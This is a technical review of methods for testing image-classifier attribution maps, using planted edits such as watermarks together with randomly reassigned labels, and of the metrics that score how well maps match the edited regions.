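In the zebra experiment, let the watermark feature be $+1$ if the watermark is present and $-1$ if it is absent, and let the label be $+1$ for zebras and $-1$ for horses. There are equally many horses and zebras. When 15% of the zebras are marked, the feature matches the label for all the horses and 15% of the zebras, so its predictivity is 57.5%. When 25% are marked, its predictivity is 62.5%. The zebras' stripes predict the label far better, so if the network used the watermark at these levels, predictivity alone cannot explain why.

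Availability is harder to define. *Sometimes less is more* lists several proposals from earlier work. One is that patterns that vary slowly across an image are simple and therefore easy to learn. Another measures availability by how well a linear model can predict the feature from the untrained network's internal activations.

Hermann and colleagues created artificial data in which they could change a cue's predictivity and availability independently. They found that networks can prefer a more available cue even when another cue predicts the label better. Changing the size, colour or spatial frequency of image backgrounds also affected how readily networks used the background. According to the summary in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), deeper networks preferred available cues more strongly, and the theoretical analysis found no such preference in linear models.

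Later work links a cue's availability to how much of the variation in the images it accounts for. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) tests this with coloured handwritten digits. The network has to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and 90% of the low digits are red and 90% of the high digits are green. Colour accounts for about 25% of the variance in the pixel values, and the paper argues that networks learn such high-variance features early in training. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) adds patches to handwritten digits and finds that larger patches make the shortcut more available.

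These results matter for Zhou and colleagues' bird photographs because the faintest edits change very little of the image. A network could easily rely on the bird's plumage instead of such an edit, even if the edit matched the label perfectly. Small cues are not always hard to learn, however. Birchfield's white square covers only 2.4% of the image, but its colour and position never change, and the network came to rely on it heavily.

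### Cues that nobody planted

Networks also learn cues that were in the data by accident. Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that about 20% of the training images of horses in PASCAL VOC carried a copyright tag, and that classifiers learned to use it. Hinns and Martens cite this case as a reason to study uncommon watermarks. In their own experiment, a 20% share was enough for the watermark to stand out in the attribution maps but had little effect on accuracy.

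Many photographs in ImageNet's "carton" class similarly contain a watermark, which classifiers use to predict that label. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Scanner type may leave traces across the whole image, so this cue would be harder than a tag or watermark to represent with a local edit.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, criticise earlier research for assuming that a dataset contains only one shortcut. Real photographs contain many cues, such as backgrounds and textures, and reducing a network's reliance on one can increase its reliance on another. Likewise, a network may use other content in a photograph instead of a planted watermark. Even a high spurious score doesn't measure how much the network still uses the original content, so Zhou and colleagues also change the labels.

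## How label reassignment makes the edit necessary

Label reassignment is the random change of labels that makes a network need the edit to reach high accuracy. Suppose the two classes are common ravens (positive) and fish crows (negative), and the edit is a watermark. In the procedure of Zhou and colleagues, a program goes through the photographs one at a time:

1. It takes a photograph and its original label.
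2. It keeps the label with probability $r$ and otherwise flips it to the other class.
3. If the new label is positive, it adds the watermark. If the new label is negative, it leaves the photograph unchanged.

The watermark therefore matches the new label in every photograph, including those with flipped labels. With $r = 0.9$ and 1,000 training photographs of each species, the positive class contains about 900 ravens and 100 fish crows, all with a watermark. With $r = 0.5$, each class contains about 500 of each species, so knowing the species doesn't help predict the label.

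### The accuracy ceiling

Consider a network that ignores the watermark but recognises the species perfectly. If it always answers with the original label, it is correct whenever the program kept that label, which happens with probability $r$. If it always answers with the opposite label, it is correct with probability $1-r$. Mixing the two strategies gives an accuracy somewhere in between. The network can't choose the better answer for each photograph, because the flips are random and nothing in the original content shows whether a flip happened. The highest accuracy it can expect is therefore

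$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

This ceiling is lowest at $r = 0.5$. It rises again at smaller values because at $r = 0.1$ the program flips nearly all the labels, and a network can reach 90% accuracy by learning the species with their names swapped.

A real network that ignores the edit would usually do worse, because it also confuses the species. If it tells them apart with accuracy $a$, its accuracy on the new labels is $ar + (1-a)(1-r)$. Counts published by Zhou and colleagues show that when their eight-species network classified a raven or fish crow as one of these two species, it chose the right one about 63% of the time. At $r = 0.9$, a network with that ability would match only about 60% of the new labels, compared with a ceiling of 90%.

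For $K$ classes, a matrix $R$ replaces the single number $r$. Its entry $R_{i,j}$ is the probability that a photograph from class $i$ gets the new label $j$, so each row adds up to one. For a photograph from class $i$, the best guess without the edit is the label with the largest entry in row $i$. No guess can succeed more often than the largest entry in the whole matrix, so

$$p^* = \max_{i,j} R_{i,j}$$

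This ceiling can be higher than necessary. If three equally common classes have 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as their largest entries, the formula gives 80%, but the expected accuracy of a network that ignores the edit is at most the average of the three, about 63%. The formula is still safe to use, because a ceiling that is too high only makes reliance harder to prove.

### From accuracy to reliance

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of ground truth: the features that are responsible for the label in the data, and the features that influence the model's prediction. Editing the photographs settles only which features predict the label. To conclude that the network uses the edit, a tester needs an accuracy above the ceiling and four premises:

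- **The flips are random.** If the program flipped labels more often for dark photographs, for example, a network could beat the ceiling by looking at brightness.
- **All traces of the edit are inside the joint effective region.** Preparing the images for the network can break this condition. If a program rescaled each photograph by its own average brightness, dimming the centre would change every pixel. Zhou and colleagues rescale all photographs with the same fixed values, taken from ImageNet, which avoids the problem.
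- **The edit predicts the new label better than the original content does.** A watermark on every positive photograph and no negative one makes 100% accuracy possible. Suppose instead that 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives had one. At $r = 0.9$, a network that recognised the species perfectly would have no reason to overrule the species because of the watermark, so even the best network would stay at the ceiling.
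- **The test photographs are not in the training set.** Networks can memorise random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), networks fitted completely random labels on CIFAR-10 perfectly, without any change to the usual training settings. High training accuracy therefore proves nothing here. Memorising the training photographs doesn't help on the test set, because the program flips each test label independently.

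Under these conditions, a network whose expected accuracy exceeds $p^*$ must use information from the joint effective region.

The size of the excess also shows how often the edit matters. If a tester removes the edits from all the test photographs and runs the network again, its answers can no longer depend on the edits, so its expected accuracy is at most $p^*$. If its accuracy with the edits was $p$, its answers must have changed for at least a share $p - p^*$ of the photographs. At $r = 0.5$ and 95% accuracy, that share is 45%. Only about half of the photographs had an edit to remove, so removing it changes the answer for at least about 90% of the edited ones.

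At $r = 0.5$, this argument also avoids Zhou and colleagues' objection to BAM that removing a cue produces images unlike the training data. The training set contains many unedited photographs of both species, so removing a photograph's watermark produces an image similar to those the network was trained on.

### Ruling out luck

A network that ignores the edit can still beat the ceiling on a small test set if the random flips happen to suit its answers. Zhou and colleagues bound this risk with the binomial distribution. If the network's chance of being correct is at most $p^*$ for each photograph, its chance of getting at least $k$ out of $N$ correct is at most

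$$\sum_{n=k}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

Each pair of species has 200 test photographs, so an accuracy of 95% means 190 correct answers. The table gives the bound for each value of $r$ in the bird experiments and the smallest share of answers that must depend on the edit if the network's expected accuracy is 95%.

| $r$ | Ceiling | Chance of at least 190 correct without using the edit | Smallest share of answers that depend on the edit |
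|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | $1.5 \times 10^{-44}$ | 45% |
| 0.6 | 60% | $1.8 \times 10^{-30}$ | 35% |
| 0.7 | 70% | $5.6 \times 10^{-19}$ | 25% |
| 0.8 | 80% | $1.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | 15% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.0081 | 5% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 1 | 0% |

At $r = 0.5$, a network that ignores the edit has practically no chance of reaching 95% accuracy by luck. At $r = 0.9$, the chance is about 1 in 124. Zhou and colleagues trained 20 networks at this setting. If all 20 had ignored the edit and each had its own random flips, the chance that at least one would reach 95% could be as high as 15%. All 20 exceeded 95%, which luck cannot plausibly explain. Enlarging the test set to 1,000 photographs would lower the chance for a single network at $r = 0.9$ to below one in a hundred million.

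These figures hold only if a network without the edit would recognise the species perfectly. This is roughly plausible for two very different birds, such as a common tern and a fish crow. For species that networks often confuse, the real chance is much smaller.

At $r = 1$, the program flips no labels and the guarantee no longer holds. A network could reach 100% from the species alone, so a perfect score doesn't show that it uses the watermark. The 2020 test with dogs and birds had this weakness, since a network could predict the label equally well from the animal or the background.

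At $r = 0.5$, accuracy well below 95% is enough to prove that a network relies on the edit. A network that ignored the edit would have less than one chance in a hundred million of classifying at least 140 of the 200 photographs (70%) correctly. Zhou and colleagues still include only networks above 95% in the experiment that compares attribution methods on each type of edit, and about 70% of the 100 runs reached that level. The stricter threshold excludes networks that use the edit but may often follow something else, such as one with 70% accuracy. When such a network follows something else, low attribution on the edit might be correct.

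### Which pixels the network uses

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, object that a network trained on a designed dataset may use only some of the features the designers planted. They trained a network on two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top-left edge, and the other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower-right edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when only the edge objects were present. With only the central objects, its accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network had ignored the central objects.

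Two images are weak evidence for this conclusion, and an image with half of its objects missing may be unlike the network's training images. But in general, several models can be equally accurate while using different information, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. In the bird photographs, a network could detect the watermark by its white letters, its black digits or both, with the same accuracy.

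Zhou and colleagues infer only that the network uses something in the joint effective region, and this objection does not refute that. A map that marks the letters and a map that marks the digits both stay inside the region. The objection does count against any test that requires high scores on every watermark pixel, or that relies on knowing which of those pixels matter most.

### Pixels outside the region

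Zhou and colleagues argue that features outside the joint region cannot contribute to high performance. At $r = 0.5$, this is true of those features on their own, because they do not predict the new label, but they may help in combination with the edit. Suppose the edit dims the centre of each positive photograph. A dark centre could then be the result of dimming or of the bird being a black raven. A network might distinguish the two by comparing the centre with its surroundings. The surrounding pixels would then be a suppressor, a feature that makes the network more accurate even though it does not predict the label on its own.

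Pixels outside the watermark can also affect a network's output without improving its accuracy. For example, a network could add 10 to the positive class's logit if there is a watermark and subtract 10 if there isn't, then add 3 for a raven and subtract 3 for a fish crow. If it predicts the positive class whenever the logit is above zero, its prediction always matches the watermark and is always correct. The species still changes the logit by 6, so a faithful map of the logit could give the bird some attribution.

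Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that features outside the region might distract an imperfect network, but they consider the effect small because it can account for at most the 5% of answers that are wrong. However, the error rate limits only how often a distraction causes a wrong answer and not, as the example shows, how much it changes the logit that an attribution method explains.

### What a pass or a failure means

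The setup that provides this guarantee is unrealistic. At $r = 0.5$, nothing a network could learn about birds would help it classify new photographs, so it is in effect a watermark detector. Zhou and colleagues also train from random weights instead of starting with a network pretrained on ImageNet. No one would deploy such a model, whereas a deployed classifier probably combines many cues. Raising $r$ makes the task more like an ordinary one but weakens the evidence that the network needs the edit.

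*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) offers a compromise, developed for text classifiers. It keeps the original examples and their labels, then adds copies of some examples with a planted word that determines the label. One model trains on the mixture and another on the original data alone. The two should perform about equally well on ordinary test examples. A separate test set, in which every example contains a planted word, shows whether the first model uses that word to predict the label. Because the first model can still classify ordinary examples, it resembles a deployed model more closely than a network trained entirely on random labels does.

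An unrealistic model can still expose a bad attribution method. Zhang and colleagues formalise the reason. Let $A$ be an attribution method, $D$ a dataset, $M$ a measure of faithfulness and $\mathcal{F}$ the class of models for which the method is supposed to work. The method is faithful across the class, at a required level $\gamma$, if

$$M(A(f,D), f, D) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F}$$

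A single model can disprove the claim by falling below $\gamma$, but it cannot establish it. Developers usually present attribution methods as suitable for image classifiers in general, which includes a standard architecture such as ResNet-34 trained on reassigned labels. A defender could reply that the method is meant only for networks trained on meaningful labels. That would exempt the method from this test, but the defender would then have to explain why the labels matter, since the method's formula is the same for both kinds of network.

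Sarpong and Commey draw the same distinction for another test, which replaces a network's weights with random values and checks whether the attribution map changes. A map that stays the same cannot be explaining the network, but a method that passes the test may still be uninformative.

### Rehearsing on a model with a known cue

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a "dry run" before analysing the model they care about. The developers first train a model that is guaranteed to use a known feature, then check whether their chosen attribution method highlights it. Zhou and colleagues compare these checks to unit tests, the small tests that programmers run on individual parts of a program.

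For the X-ray classifier, a developer could take X-rays without timestamps, reassign the labels with $r = 0.5$ and print a timestamp on every image in the new positive class. They would train a network of the same design as the real classifier and confirm that its accuracy on separate test images is far above 50%. They would then compute attribution maps with the settings they plan to use later, including the baseline for Integrated Gradients or the way LIME divides the image into patches.

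If the maps give the timestamp's corner low scores, the method can miss a timestamp that a network depends on, so low scores there for the real network would be no evidence that it ignores the timestamp. If the maps highlight the corner, the method has passed for only one cue in one network. The real network may rely on a fainter cue or combine the timestamp with signs of disease, so the developer should repeat the test with other edits, each of which requires another training run.

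## How the accuracy of an attribution map is measured

Once a network is known to use an edit, the tester computes an attribution map for each test photograph and measures how well the map matches the labelled region. Researchers have proposed many formulas for measuring this match, and the choice of formula can determine which attribution method scores best.

In the formulas below, $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, $D$ is the number of pixels in the image, $R$ is the labelled region and $\rho = |R|/D$ is the fraction of the image that $R$ covers. A useful method has to beat the expected result of a random map, whose scores are unrelated to pixel position.

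As an example, take a grid of 10 by 10 pixels with a region of 20 pixels, so $\rho$ is 20%. Two methods produce these maps:

| | Scores inside the region (20 pixels) | Scores outside (80 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Map A | 6 pixels score 10, 14 score 0 | 20 pixels score 1, 60 score 0 |
| Map B | 20 pixels score 3 | 1 pixel scores 4, 79 score 1 |

Map A strongly marks a small part of the region. Map B marks all of it, but also faintly marks the rest of the image.

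### The share of the scores inside the region

Zhou and colleagues use the attribution share, which they write as Attr%:

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

A random map has an expected share of $\rho$, here 20%. Map A's share is 60/80, or 75%, and map B's is 60/143, or 42%. Both maps have 60 points inside the region, but the haze of low scores in map B adds up to 79 points. Many low-scoring pixels can therefore outweigh a region that stands out clearly.

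The share also ignores where in the region the scores fall, so a single non-zero pixel anywhere inside is enough for 100%.

Clark and colleagues instead divide the mean score in the region by the mean score in the whole image. This relative importance is the attribution share divided by the region's size:

$$\mathrm{RI}(R) = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}|s_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|} = \frac{\mathrm{Attr\%}(R)}{\rho}$$

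A random map gets 1, and the highest possible value is $1/\rho$, which is 5 on the grid. Map A gets 3.75 and map B gets 2.1.

The formula can convert published results from one measure to the other. In one experiment by Zhou and colleagues, GradientSHAP's average share was 69%, and the regions covered 40% of the image on average. That is 0.69/0.40, or about 1.7 times the random level. Clark and colleagues found a relative importance of about 2 for a watermark of 1,983 pixels in images of 128 by 128, which means its pixels scored about twice the average. The watermark covers 12% of the image, so its share of the total score was about 24%, and the other 76% lay outside it.

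### Why the region's size matters

Suppose that every pixel inside a region scores 10 and every pixel outside scores 1. The contrast is the same for a small region and a large one, but the results are not:

| Region size | Attribution share | Relative importance | Highest possible relative importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 40% | 87% | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The map with the large region scores better on attribution share, while the one with the small region scores better on relative importance. Readers can interpret either score only if the tester also reports the size of the region.

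A third formula depends only on the contrast. With $\bar{s}_{\text{in}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{out}}$ for the mean scores inside and outside the region, it is

$$\frac{\bar{s}_{\text{in}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{in}} + \bar{s}_{\text{out}}}$$

This measure gives 0.91 for both regions in the table and 0.5 for a random map. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) uses it and counts an object in a picture as relevant to a question if the object scores above 0.55.

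This formula gives 0.77 for the published GradientSHAP result and 0.70 for the published watermark result, which are much closer together than their shares of 69% and 24%. Pixels inside the region scored on average about 3.3 times as much as those outside it in the GradientSHAP result, and about 2.3 times as much in the watermark result. This does not show which method is better, because the networks and images were different.

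### One quantity, several names

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) introduced relevance mass accuracy in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, for rendered scenes where the position of every object is known. It is the sum of the scores on the relevant objects divided by the sum over the whole image, which is the same as the attribution share except for how it treats signs. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) calls this fraction SCH. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a software package for testing attribution methods, calls it the mask proportion.

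Results under these names are comparable only if the testers treated negative scores in the same way. A negative score marks a pixel that lowers the output for the class. Suppose the scores inside the region are +6 and −4, and those outside are +5 and −5:

| Scores counted | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 10/20 | 50% |
| Positive scores only | 6/11 | 55% |
| All scores with their signs | 2/2 | 100% |

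The last version is unreliable because positive and negative scores cancel. If the −5 outside were −6, the total would be 1 and the share would be 200%. Zhou and colleagues use absolute values, and Lee and colleagues do the same for images. For text, Lee and colleagues keep the signs in the numerator and count only positive scores in the denominator, so the result can be negative. It averaged −0.006 for Integrated Gradients on one language model.

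Absolute values are appropriate for testing whether the map marks the edit at all. Cedro and Chlebus (2026) object in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* that absolute values ignore the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. Their dual-polarity precision measures the fraction of the positive scores inside the region and the fraction of the negative scores outside it. For a random map, these fractions are $\rho$ and $1-\rho$.

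This rule can penalise a correct map of an edited photograph. Suppose a watermark indicates the class "raven" and the tester asks for a map of the "fish crow" logit. The watermark lowers that logit, so a correct map gives the watermark negative scores, which dual-polarity precision counts as errors. This problem is less likely when the tester maps only the logit of the class that the edit supports.

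Colour adds another choice, because the tester has to combine the scores for red, green and blue. Clark and colleagues average the absolute values, which gives the same share as adding them. Taking the largest absolute value can change the share, and so can adding the scores before removing the signs. Suppose the region is one pixel with scores of (3, −3, 0), and the only pixel outside has (1, 1, 1):

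| How the tester combines the colours | Region | Outside | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the absolute values | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| Take the largest absolute value | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Add the scores, then remove the sign | 0 | 3 | 0% |

A hue shift can raise red while it lowers green, so a network that detects the shift could easily produce red and green scores of opposite sign in the shifted region. Summing the channel scores before taking absolute values would then offset them against each other and hide a cue that the map had found.

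The region's boundary can differ too. By default, Lee and colleagues extend the region by 3 pixels on every side to avoid penalising methods for marking an object's edges. This enlarges a 20-by-20-pixel square by 69%, from 400 to 676 pixels, and raises the random level by the same proportion.

### Counting the highest-scoring pixels

Other measures ignore the size of the scores and use only their order. Let $F$ be the $k$ pixels with the highest scores. Precision is the fraction of these pixels that lie in the region, and recall is the fraction of the region that they cover:

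$$\mathrm{Pr} = \frac{|F \cap R|}{|F|} \qquad \mathrm{Re} = \frac{|F \cap R|}{|R|}$$

A random map has an expected precision of $\rho$ and an expected recall of $k/D$. Zhou and colleagues recommend using both measures for methods that select features without giving them different scores. A method that selected every pixel would have a recall of 100% for any region, but its precision would be $\rho$, the same as a random map's.

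The choice of $k$ limits what a method can achieve. On the grid, the top 5 pixels cannot cover more than 25% of the region, and the top 50 cannot have a precision above 40%. Arras and colleagues avoid this problem by setting $k$ to the size of the region, which makes precision and recall equal. They call the result relevance rank accuracy:

$$\mathrm{RRA} = \frac{|F \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad |F| = |R|$$

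Map B gets 95%, because 19 of its 20 highest pixels are inside the region. Map A gets only 30%, because its top 20 contains six strong pixels inside the region and 14 pixels outside it that score 1. The rest of the region scores 0. This ranking of the two methods is the reverse of their ranking by attribution share.

A random attribution map has an expected rank accuracy of $\rho$, the fraction of the image that the region covers, which varies greatly between datasets. Cedro and Chlebus use rank accuracy on three image collections with hand-drawn regions. The regions cover an average of 18.1% of the image in X-rays of COVID patients, 29.7% in photographs of pets and 1.4% in X-rays of collapsed lungs. A rank accuracy of 20% would therefore be close to chance for the COVID X-rays, below chance for the pets and about 14 times chance for the collapsed lungs.

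The measured accuracy can be misleading when many pixels have the same score, as with the zeros in a Grad-CAM map. If a program breaks ties by taking pixels in reading order, even a blank map gets 100% for a region that fills a strip along the top edge. Breaking ties at random avoids this.

### The highest point

The pointing game uses a single pixel per image. A map scores a hit if its highest point is inside the region, and the result is the proportion of images with a hit:

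$$\mathrm{PG} = \frac{\text{images with a hit}}{\text{all images}}$$

A random map would again score $\rho$. For example, Birchfield's white square covered 2.4% of each picture, so a random map would have hit it in 2.4% of images.

Arras and colleagues note that always pointing to the centre does well on ordinary photographs, because the main object is usually there. The same can be true of edited photographs if the edit, such as a dimmed circle, is always in the centre. A map that always peaked there would miss a blur near the border, so testers can avoid rewarding such a map by varying the position of the edit.

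On the grid, map A counts as a hit and map B as a miss, because map B's highest pixel is the outside pixel with a score of 4. The other 99 pixels of each map do not affect the result.

### Overlap with the region

Intersection over union compares a selected set of pixels with the region:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|F \cap R|}{|F \cup R|}$$

To compute intersection over union, the tester first has to decide which pixels count as selected, for example all those above some threshold. If the ground-truth region $R$ covers a fraction $\rho$ of the image, a random selection of $k$ pixels scores about $k\rho/(k + |R| - k\rho)$. If the tester selects the $|R|$ highest-scoring pixels and a fraction $p$ of them lie in the region (the rank accuracy), intersection over union is $p/(2-p)$, so the two measures rank methods in the same order on a given image.

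Arras and colleagues object that this measure favours maps that cover a whole object, although a classifier may use only part of it. The objection is stronger for the watermarks in the bird photographs, where the labelled rectangles cover about 15,600 pixels and the text might cover 900. If a map marked all of the text and gave every other pixel zero, selecting its non-zero pixels would give an intersection over union of 900/15,600, or 6%. Selecting the entire photograph would give 31%.

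They argue that their own two measures do not require a map to fill the object. This is true of relevance mass, which gives the perfect text map 100%, but not of rank accuracy. Rank accuracy takes the 15,600 highest-scoring pixels, and only 900 of them score above zero. If ties are broken at random, the map gets about 34%, barely above the random level of 31%. Rank accuracy is therefore a poor choice when the labelled region is much larger than the evidence inside it.

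### Areas under curves

A tester can avoid choosing $k$ by trying every value from 1 to $D$. Plotting precision against recall gives a curve, and the area under it is approximately

$$\mathrm{AUPRC} = \sum_{k=1}^{D} (\mathrm{Re}_k - \mathrm{Re}_{k-1})\,\mathrm{Pr}_k$$

A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets about $\rho$. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) uses relevance mass and the area under the ROC curve. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen pixel inside the region scores higher than a randomly chosen pixel outside, with ties counted as half. A random map gets 0.5 whatever the region's size, which makes results for different regions easier to compare.

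The area under the ROC curve can be misleadingly high when the region is small. Suppose an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has a region of 709 pixels, the average for the collapsed lungs, and a map ranks 2,000 pixels of healthy tissue first and the whole region immediately after them. The region outranks 96% of the pixels outside it, so the area is 0.96. But none of the 709 highest-ranked pixels is in the region, and a person looking at the brightest part of the map would see only healthy tissue. The area under the precision-recall curve is about 0.14.

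### Similarity to an ideal map

Instead of counting pixels in a region, a tester can draw an ideal map $m$, usually with 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and measure how similar the attribution map is to it. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(s,m) = \frac{\sum_i s_i m_i}{\|s\|\,\|m\|}$$

The cosine similarity between an attribution map and the ground-truth mask is 1 if the two are proportional. A map with the same score everywhere gets $\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of the image that the mask covers. This is 0.45 for a mask covering 20% of the image and 0.63 for one covering 40%, so a result of 0.6 may be no better than that of a uniform map.

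Domeniconi and colleagues rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 before they score it. If the rescaling subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, it removes the haze from map B, because every score of 1 becomes 0. Map B's attribution share then rises from 42% to 93%, while map A's stays at 75%. Rescaling alone can therefore reverse the order of two methods on the same measure.

The structural similarity index, which Adebayo and colleagues used for their dogs and birds in 2020, compares the two maps in small windows. In each window it combines their means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{sm}$:

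$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_s\mu_m + c_1)(2\sigma_{sm} + c_2)}{(\mu_s^2 + \mu_m^2 + c_1)(\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_m^2 + c_2)}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, and the final score is the average over all windows. The score has no single baseline for maps that contain no information about the network. Strong random noise scores close to 0, but a blank map matches the ideal map perfectly in every window outside the region. If the region covers 20% of the image, the blank map scores almost 0.8.

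Scoring trivial maps is a useful check on any measure. Domeniconi and colleagues did this for measures that need no ground truth, including Average Drop, which multiplies the image by the map and records how much confidence the classifier loses. A map with 0.5 at every pixel except for one 0 and one 1 did about as well on Average Drop as maps from real attribution methods.

### Both maps on every measure

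The table gives the results for the two maps on the grid without rescaling. It leaves out structural similarity, which depends on how the pixels are arranged.

| Measure | Map A | Map B | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution share | 75% | 42% | 20% |
| Relative importance | 3.75 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Pointing game | Hit | Miss | Hit in 20% of images |
| Precision of the top 5 | 100% | 80% | 20% |
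| Recall of the top 5 | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| Rank accuracy (top 20) | 30% | 95% | 20% |
| Intersection over union (top 20) | 18% | 90% | About 11% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.45 | 0.87 | About 0.20 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Cosine similarity to the ideal map | 0.54 | 0.81 | About 0.39 for uniform noise |

Map A does better on measures that depend on the strongest scores or on their total, and map B does better on measures that reward covering the region. The correct ranking depends on what the network uses. If the edit is a short text in a large rectangle, map A's six pixels could be the text. If the edit is a stripe of noise and the network uses all of it, map B is more accurate.

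A tester usually knows only that the network uses something inside the region. Attribution share is then the safer measure, because a correct map can score 100% without filling the region. Its main drawback is that it penalises faint attribution outside the region that a viewer might ignore, so a ranking measure is worth reporting too.

### Averages over images

Averaging a method's results over many photographs can hide a failure. Suppose half of the photographs have an edit and the region covers 40% of the image. One method has an attribution share of 70% for every photograph. Another has 100% for the edited photographs and 40% for the unedited ones. Both average 70%, but the second method does no better than a random map on the unedited photographs. In the X-ray example, a developer could not use it to learn why the network predicted "no cancer" for an image without a timestamp.

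Zhou and colleagues report the average for each class separately. Clark and colleagues also separate images with the watermark from those without it. Relative importance was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, so a combined average of 1.5 would describe neither group.

Averaging over regions of different sizes causes a smaller problem. Suppose a method places 30% of its attribution in a region covering 10% of one image, and 60% in a region covering 60% of another. Its relative importance is 3 in the first image and 1 in the second, so the average is 2. Dividing the average share by the average region size gives only 45/35, or about 1.3. The 1.7 calculated for GradientSHAP is approximate for the same reason. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by plotting each network's attribution share against the size of its region, with a diagonal line marking the random level.

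## What score a correct method should receive

When the labels are random ($r = 0.5$) and a network still classifies almost every photograph correctly, Zhou and colleagues expect a correct map to put close to 100% of its attribution in the joint effective region, whatever the region's size. They reason that only the edit predicts the label. However, the network may also need other pixels to recognise the edit.

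They similarly expect the attribution of a feature unrelated to the label, such as a white border on randomly chosen images, to fall to zero as the network improves, because they think relying on such a feature can only harm accuracy. However, some classifiers need a feature that is unrelated to the label.

### A feature that only cancels noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe a classifier with two inputs. The label $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first input is the label plus noise, and the second is the same noise alone:

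$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of $x_1$ then matches the label about 84% of the time. Since $x_1 - x_2 = z$, a classifier that subtracts $x_2$ from $x_1$ is always right. The input $x_2$ is called a suppressor because it improves accuracy even though it is independent of the label.

The gradient of $x_1 - x_2$ is $(1, -1)$, so half of the absolute attribution falls on the suppressor. This is not an error in the gradient, which describes a linear classifier exactly. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies each weight by the value of its input, so its scores vary from example to example. For three examples with the label $+1$, they are:

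| Noise $\eta$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Attribution share of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 67% |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 33% |

In the last row, $x_1$ alone points to the wrong class, and only the suppressor corrects the answer. Wilming and colleagues give a different formula for Integrated Gradients, with squared inputs, but it also assigns the suppressor a non-zero score. They also show that LIME's scores are roughly proportional to the weights, and that the usual form of SHAP credits the suppressor too.

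The suppressor can even have the larger weight. If the two noises have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$, the weights of the best linear classifier satisfy

$$\frac{|w_2|}{|w_1|} = |c|\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

In the paper's illustration, the correlation is 0.8 and the variances are 0.8 and 0.5, so this ratio is 1.01. Keeping only the highest-scoring features would therefore not remove the suppressor. $x_2$ would also appear important in a deletion test, because the classifier makes more mistakes without it.

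### Dimmed centres and shifted hues

Lighting is a likely suppressor in photographs. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) points out that the background shows how bright the whole scene is, and that a network can use this to correct the object's brightness.

Zhou and colleagues' dimmed photographs may have the same structure, although this is an inference and not a measured result. A network may need the surroundings to tell a dimmed centre from a dark bird. Suppose it simply subtracts the average brightness $b_i$ inside the region $R$ from the average outside it, in an image of $D$ pixels:

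$$f(x) = \frac{1}{D-|R|}\sum_{i \notin R} b_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} b_i$$

The absolute derivatives add up to 1 inside the region and 1 outside it, so an exact gradient map has an attribution share of 50%. That is barely above the score of a random map if the dimmed circle covers 40% of the image, and below it if the circle covers 60%.

The hue shift raises a similar problem, because the colours in the stripe may look wrong only next to the colours beside it. Watermarks and noise are easier to recognise on their own, because letters have a distinctive shape and randomly coloured pixels differ from their neighbours within the stripe. An expected share of 100% is therefore safer for these two edits than for dimming or hue shifts.

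A tester can estimate how much the surroundings help by training a second network on photographs with everything outside the region painted grey. If the second network is as accurate as the original, the surroundings are unnecessary, although the original may still use them.

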